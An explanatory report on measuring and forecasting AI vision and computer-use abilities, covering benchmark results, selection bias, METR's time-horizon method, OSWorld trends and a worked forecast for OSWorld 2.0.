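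Extra reasoning also does little to reduce many of these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for sixteen correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. On ActiveVision, spending almost a hundred times as much per question raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%. But Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning brought GPT-6 Astra up to the reference level in 3D object detection, where a model may recognise an object but still has to work out its size and orientation. The highest reasoning settings could cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for little improvement.

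### Resolution and patches

Shrinking an image or cutting it into patches can lose small details, as with the bus sign. This plausibly explains the low scores on small objects in satellite images. The clearest evidence comes from the video questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where giving GPT-6 Astra up to 500 frames instead of 10 raised its score by 17.9 points.

Resolution explains less of the failure on still images. Guo and colleagues rejected any question whose answer became obvious in an enlarged, high-resolution crop, yet GPT-6 Astra got only 55.6% of the image questions right. HumanSightBench can't isolate the effect of resolution, because some models received resized images and others the originals, and the human annotators could zoom in. A proper test would give the same model the same images at several resolutions.

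### What the training data leave out

Captions rarely describe where things are, and the caption-trained SigLIP 2 had a much larger depth error than DINOv3. Training on captions might therefore produce models that describe images well but measure poorly, which is roughly the pattern in the survey.

This explanation is hard to test on the leading closed models because their developers publish little about their encoders. Kimi K3, whose encoder was trained from scratch together with its language model, allows a partial test. It has the same weakness, with a depth error of 1.00 and a reconstruction error of 1.96, both worse than GPT-6 Astra's. So a model can have this weakness without starting from a separate caption-trained encoder, although Kimi K3 may still have learned mostly from text with little information about distance.

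FlowBench gives better evidence that models lack suitable training examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on about 420,000 questions about simulated rooms. Its score on new simulated rooms rose from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above GPT-6 Astra's 60.2%. Its score on real photographs rose from 42.7% to 59.6%, although the fine-tuning used no real images. Some of the gain on simulated rooms may come from learning the style of the questions, but the gain on photographs is hard to explain unless the model also learned something about space.

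A simulator produced these questions and answers automatically. When a weakness comes from missing examples that software can generate, a developer may be able to reduce it within one training cycle. A forecast based on the slow trend of earlier models would miss that improvement. Pathology is a less favourable case because experts have to provide the labels.

### Looking only once

People move their eyes around a picture as they work on a problem, whereas most vision-language models convert the picture into tokens once, before they start to reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can still look again by shifting its attention among the image tokens as it reasons, but they argue that in practice models do this poorly.

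The study tested whether tools could make up for this weakness, using three coding agents that could crop and enlarge the pictures and write programs to analyse them. Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, with each problem taking about 14 minutes and costing $7.63. The agents gained most on comparing shapes, which a program can measure, and least on following paths. None solved any of the five problems that required counting the loops in a tangle. In one maze, an agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as an open corridor. The agent then drew its route over the picture, which made the error plainly visible, but still submitted the route.

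Looking again therefore helps only if the model can interpret what it sees. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tools cut failures from 944 to 759 across four combinations of model and agent software. Failures to notice a visible clue fell from 154 to 110. But errors in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

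Choosing where to look appears to be a skill of its own. In *3DHarnessBench* (2026), models inspect a 3D object from viewpoints they select, then write code to rebuild it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after very few views. In a test on only ten objects, its reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Fable 5 had collected. MiniMax M3 took many repetitive views, and giving it better ones solved only part of its problem.

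### Questions selected because models fail

Some of the apparent weakness comes from how researchers build their tests. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already handled well. *Humanity's First Exam* included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even the survey of 34 abilities favoured benchmarks on which models could still improve. None of these scores estimates how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

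The size of the effect is visible in GPT-6 Astra's own results:

| Skill | Survey of 34 abilities | HumanSightBench, best of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1% | 58.0% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 27.5% |

The two sets of pictures also differ in other ways. For example, HumanSightBench's reading questions include less common languages and complicated layouts. Even so, a reader who saw only one column would badly misjudge what the model can do.

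The choice of questions doesn't account for the whole gap between models and people. ActiveVision uses types of problem chosen for their expected difficulty, but a program generated the individual problems at random. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, human reviewers decided which questions to keep based on whether people agreed on the answer. Models trailed people by a wide margin on both benchmarks.

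Choosing questions because an older model happened to get them wrong can also make progress look faster than it is. It pushes that model's score below its real ability, but doesn't lower the scores of newer models that played no part in the selection in the same way. Sixteen of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* came out after the questions were finished, so comparing those 16 with one another is fairly safe. Comparing them with the models used to choose the questions would exaggerate the improvement.

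## Measured rates of progress and how to forecast from them

One month's score can't show how fast a skill is improving, and scores from differently chosen questions are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares skills by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In mid-2025, METR estimated that computer use from screenshots was about two years behind software tasks. Results from the following year fit that estimate fairly well. But METR found much slower progress in self-driving, and its method could not measure video understanding.

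### How METR infers a time horizon

METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. The model behind it is a logistic curve:

p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h/t))

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the model's time horizon. The constant c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 for a question with four options, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When guessing can't help, p = 0.5 for a task as long as the horizon.

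The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks it averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.82. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

Fitting both h and β requires results for separate tasks or groups of tasks, but many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For these, METR assumes β is 0.6 and finds the h that makes the average predicted score equal the published one. For example, if a benchmark has three tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, an overall score of 50% implies a horizon of 4 minutes, and 70% implies 13 minutes.

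The method becomes unreliable when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. A score of 90% on the same three tasks implies a horizon of 77 minutes, almost five times the length of the longest task. If the true β were 1.2, the horizon would be only 29 minutes. METR warns of large errors when the estimated horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. On METR's own software tasks, horizons inferred from overall scores were usually within 25% of the original estimates, and always within a factor of two.

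| Domain | Time horizon, early to mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable in detail | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | Not measurable | – |

The estimate for computer use from screenshots comes from a single benchmark, OSWorld, in which a model operates ordinary desktop programs. METR took the human times from recorded demonstrations and lengthened them to allow for people's failures. It had no separate results for short and long tasks, so it could not check how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

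For driving, METR instead treated an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at random with an average gap of k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which equals one half at t = k · ln 2. An average gap of 60 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The data came from surveys and phone apps, and drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure describes Tesla's product rather than the state of the art.

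### From a gap to a number of years

The delay implied by a gap between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of the gap multiplied by the doubling time. A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50 = 5.6 doublings. The table uses METR's recent doubling time for software, its longer-term average of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026), and its rate for Tesla.

| Doubling time | 40-fold gap | 50-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
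|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 196 days | 2.9 years | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 20 months | 8.9 years | 9.4 years | 11.1 years |

An error in the growth rate matters far more here than an error in the gap. Widening the gap from 40-fold to 100-fold adds about five months at the fastest rate, but lengthening the doubling time from four months to twenty adds over seven years.

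These are the times needed to reach the level software has today, which is not the same as catching up, because software keeps improving. If both skills double every four months, computer use stays two years behind, with time horizons 50 times shorter. If software doubles every four months and computer use every twenty, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold each year. Forecasters should therefore say whether they expect a visual skill to reach a fixed level or to match text.

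### Why the length of a video does not measure difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder. In programming they are, because a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong. METR excludes a benchmark when more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video questions fail this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taking 1 minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, and without correcting for guessing, the slope is about 0.14. By METR's extrapolation, the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a horizon of over 16 hours. Software horizons in 2024, when the model was released, were a small fraction of that.

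Long stretches of irrelevant video might explain this result, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts changed accuracy by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3).

METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. A question about who enters a room after the phone rings requires finding two moments, whether the film lasts five minutes or two hours. People with a video player can also skip ahead, so the running time doesn't measure human effort either. A long video leaves a model fewer tokens for each frame, which limits its input but doesn't add steps. Accuracy on brief events, at a stated frame rate, would be a better quantity to forecast.

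### What happened on OSWorld

OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks done on a computer, was released in April 2024. People completed 72.4% of them, and GPT-4o completed about 5%. In a sample of 550 failed attempts, over 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models often described the right action but clicked in the wrong place, so a large part of the difficulty was locating targets precisely on the screen.

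XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of OSWorld, in which the developers addressed more than 300 reported faults. Websites had changed, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring programs rejected correct answers. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. The middle column covers single models that work only by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The last column also includes systems that write code, combine several models or choose among several attempts.

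| Results up to | Best single model, screen only | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 43.9% | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | 62.9% | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Early August 2026 | 86.0% | 90.2% |

In December 2025, a system that could write code and made ten attempts at each task became the first to pass the human score of 72.4%. Single models working from the screen passed it in April 2026. The human score dates from before the repairs, which probably made the tasks easier for people too, so passing it doesn't prove that the models are better than people at these tasks.

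With a doubling time of four months, METR's model would have predicted this date to within about three weeks. If all tasks are equally long and the slope is 0.6, the logit of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), should rise by 0.6/4 = 0.15 a month. Going from 43.9% in late July 2025 to the human score of 72.4% raises the logit by 1.21, which would take about eight months, until the end of March 2026. The first official screen-only result above the human score came on 20 April. At the slower rate of 196 days per doubling, the predicted date would have been late August. But this calculation uses hindsight, since a forecaster in July 2025 would not have known which rate to choose.

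*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. The best official result in early August was 60.8%, from a system that could write code. The first result above 65% came in October, from a system that made ten attempts, and a single model that used only the screen passed 65% in March 2026. The forecast was therefore a few months or most of a year too early, depending on the kind of system intended. That error is small compared with the gap between a four-month and a twenty-month doubling time.

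The same results suggest why computer use improved so quickly. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 23.0% on its own in July 2025. Systems that combined o3 with a small model that found where to click, or with other supporting software, scored between 51% and 56%. Some of these systems could also write code, so better clicking may not account for the whole gain. But o3 clearly had much of the necessary reasoning before it could use a screen well.

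Models have since become much better at pointing to targets in screenshots. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. XLANG Lab attributes the success of leading models in 2025 mainly to large collections of recorded human actions. So the shared architecture made rapid improvement possible, but developers also had to collect the right data.

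### Longer tasks on a computer

High scores on OSWorld are weak evidence that a model can do work that takes a person hours, because half of the benchmark's tasks take a person about two minutes or less. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model must claim travel expenses by reading a guide, matching receipts with bank records and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. All models received screenshots and had up to 500 steps.

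Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, did best in the first results, from June 2026. It completed 20.6% of tasks in full and met 54.8% of the scoring checkpoints, which average about 27 per task. Task length affected success, unlike in video. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and none of the models compared by length completed any task over 163 minutes.

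METR's formula gives similar horizons from both benchmarks. If every OSWorld task took two minutes, a score of 83.5% would imply a horizon of about 13 minutes, or 18 with METR's correction for human failures. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 96 minutes, a score of 20.6% would imply about 20 minutes. In early 2025 the horizon was around 2 minutes, a fiftieth of the 100-minute horizon for software. Growing from 2 minutes to 20 in about 15 months means doubling every four and a half months. This estimate is rough because it replaces a wide range of task lengths with one number and assumes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

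Software time horizons grew over the same period. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, cites a software horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best models were near 16 hours by then, software horizons were still about 50 times as long as those for computer use. That would fit METR's finding that the two grow at similar rates, with computer use improving fast but not catching up.

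The remaining failures on OSWorld 2.0 mostly come from losing track of constraints, missing new information, guessing instead of asking the user, and submitting work without checking it, rather than from visual errors. GPT-5.5 met 51.2% of checkpoints on tasks tagged as needing visual and spatial precision, compared with an average of 49.5% over all tasks. Computer-use scores partly measured clicking accuracy in 2024 but largely measured memory and self-checking by 2026, so a trend line through both years doesn't track a single visual skill.

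### ARC-AGI-3: a visual game supplied as numbers

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a coloured grid of up to 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four frontier models with scores of 0.1% to 0.5% at its March launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

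This rise is weak evidence of better vision. People see coloured squares, but an AI agent receives a text grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*. The designers intended to test reasoning rather than perception. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a hand-built strategy, and ARC Prize concluded that models were not limited by how well they perceived the grid.

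Images can help, but they aren't necessary. One prizewinning entry could choose between the text grid and a rendered image, and ARC Prize reports that its developers credited images with part of their gains. The software project Strands Agents says that, with its tools, Claude Opus 5 solved every level from text alone. The model's ordinary score was about 30%.

The scoring rule also makes progress look more sudden. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

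S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many, the most allowed, scores 4%. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first of five levels, at human speed, scores 1/15, or 6.7%, for the game. A model can therefore get much better at understanding the games while its score stays near zero.

Changing the setup also raised the same model's score by 37 points, without any change in its training. The setup behind the 99.9% result kept the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories, while the standard one carried forward only the model's own written notes. Before the launch, ARC Prize had forecast that models would still need more actions than people even when they could win, but within six months GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

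### A decade of image descriptions

Describing a picture is closer to pure vision and has a longer record. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. Half came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and half were film frames chosen for complicated social behaviour. For each image, 20 people wrote a description and 50 others voted on the best. The study then used text embeddings to measure how close each model's description was in meaning to the winner.

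On the everyday scenes, the four older models already matched the lowest-ranked human descriptions, so later progress looks modest. On the film frames, the same models did much worse than any human group. For example, a model from 2017 described a boy receiving an injection as "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". The five newer models came close to the best human descriptions of these frames. A forecaster who had followed only the everyday scenes would have missed most of the improvement. The newer models did about as well on another 100 images that had never been online, so they had probably not just memorised the films.

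Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the mistakes into five types:

| Type of error | Average similarity to the best description | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a relevant object | 0.405 | Rare |
| Misidentifying an object | 0.411 | Rare |
| Inventing an object | 0.381 | Rare |
| Leaving out an object it had recognised | 0.467 | Rare |
| Relying on different parts of the image than people do | 0.560 | Still occurs |

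Descriptions without any of these errors averaged 0.71. The last type is more a difference from people than a mistake, and it lowers similarity the least. To detect it, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and compared how models' and people's descriptions changed.

The decline in errors is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the researchers identified missed objects differently for older and newer models. For the older models, they used the object detector's output. The newer models don't provide such output, so the researchers asked them questions about each picture instead. A one-sentence description also rarely depends on an exact count or distance, so the study is compatible with the trouble models still had with measuring and counting in late 2026.

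### Fast catch-up or a separate clock

These results support two views of how visual abilities progress. The first is that a visual skill improves quickly once developers work on it, because images and text share an architecture. The best evidence for this is OSWorld, a benchmark where failures mostly involved imprecise clicks. Single models went from 44% to 86% on it in a year, roughly the rate that software results implied. The regular relation between text scores and average image scores also supports this view.

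In the second view, precise and physical skills improve at their own pace. Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year is the clearest example, though it may reflect the computer in the car and the company's choices as much as the difficulty of vision. Models that read text almost perfectly also remain weak at depth and pathology. METR notes that benchmarks tend to be cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that researchers may choose domains where progress is about to happen. Both effects would make the first view look stronger than it should.

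Predictions about replacing people at visual work have a poor record. A decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. In September 2026, Fortune ran a headline beside Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, saying that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technicians. The shortage shows that demand for people in the field had not disappeared, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans, because technicians operate the scanners. Another headline noted that Tesla's fine print still required the 93-year-old driver in its advertisement to watch the road.

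The first view seems right for skills for which software can produce examples and check the results, such as clicking a button or judging distances in a simulated room. The second is safer where experts must supply the answers, or where rare failures have serious consequences. A driving system that fails once in 1,000 hours would score 99.9% on a test of one-hour trips, but it could not replace a driver. Reaching one failure in a million hours takes ten more doublings of the time between failures, or nearly 17 years at Tesla's measured rate.

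Some forecasts can't be scored yet. METR suggested in July 2025 that in domains where time horizons were seconds or minutes, they might grow to days or weeks within five years. The forecast that predicting images pixel by pixel will become feasible has a similar deadline.

### Forecasting one ability

To forecast when AI will be able to do office work by looking at a screen, the first step is to replace the question with a result that anyone can check. One example is the date when a system first completes 70% of OSWorld 2.0 (76 of the 108 tasks) in full, from screenshots, on unmodified tasks and within 500 steps. The choice of full completion matters because checkpoint scores give a very different impression. The best checkpoint score by early September 2026 was 77.9%, which would already pass the threshold.

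The forecast also needs a starting score. Steel, a company that tracks published results, lists 32.0% as the best full-completion score without known changes to the tasks, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading. The official leaderboard doesn't help because it had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a list dated 3 September that includes both models. With only 108 tasks, chance alone makes a score of 32% uncertain by about 9 points either way.

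The third step is to find several plausible growth rates. Going from 32% to 70% raises the logit by 1.60, and dividing this by the monthly rise gives the waiting time from 3 September:

| Basis for the rate | Rise in logit per month | Date for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.3%) to Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.28 | February 2027 |
| OSWorld-Verified, best single model over one year | 0.17 | June 2027 |
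| Software horizons, 2019 to 2025, with a slope of 0.6 | 0.09 | February 2028 |

The first rate covers only six months and mixes two versions of the benchmark. It dates Claude Sonnet 4.6 by its official OSWorld-Verified result in March. The second rate is the best guide because it comes from a full year of the same kind of work. Its forecast date would move to September 2027 if we started from 23%, the low end of the chance interval, or to April 2027 if we started from 41%, the high end.

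The next step is to ask what limits the systems now, and whether the past rate came from fixing something else. Scores on OSWorld rose partly because models learned to click accurately, and that gain can't be repeated. OSWorld 2.0 depends more on keeping track of long tasks, and in June the models completed none of the longest ones. Some of its tasks may also turn out to be faulty, as some did in the first version. Each of these is a reason to expect a later date than the trend gives. On the other hand, developers can train on tasks that software scores automatically, and newer models may already score higher than the forecast's starting point.

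This suggests roughly even odds of reaching 70% by August 2027, with an 80% range from February 2027 to the end of 2028. The range is a judgement, and it is wider than the table's because all three rates could be wrong. For driving or reading pathology slides, where examples and checks are expensive, the slowest rate in the table would be a better starting point than the middle one, and the upper end of the range should be several years later.

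The last step is to set a date for checking the forecast before its deadline. At the middle rate, the best score passes 50% in mid-January 2027, while at the slowest rate it is about 42% by then. If the best unmodified result is still below 40% at that point, progress has been slower than even the slowest rate assumed, and the forecaster should move the whole range later.
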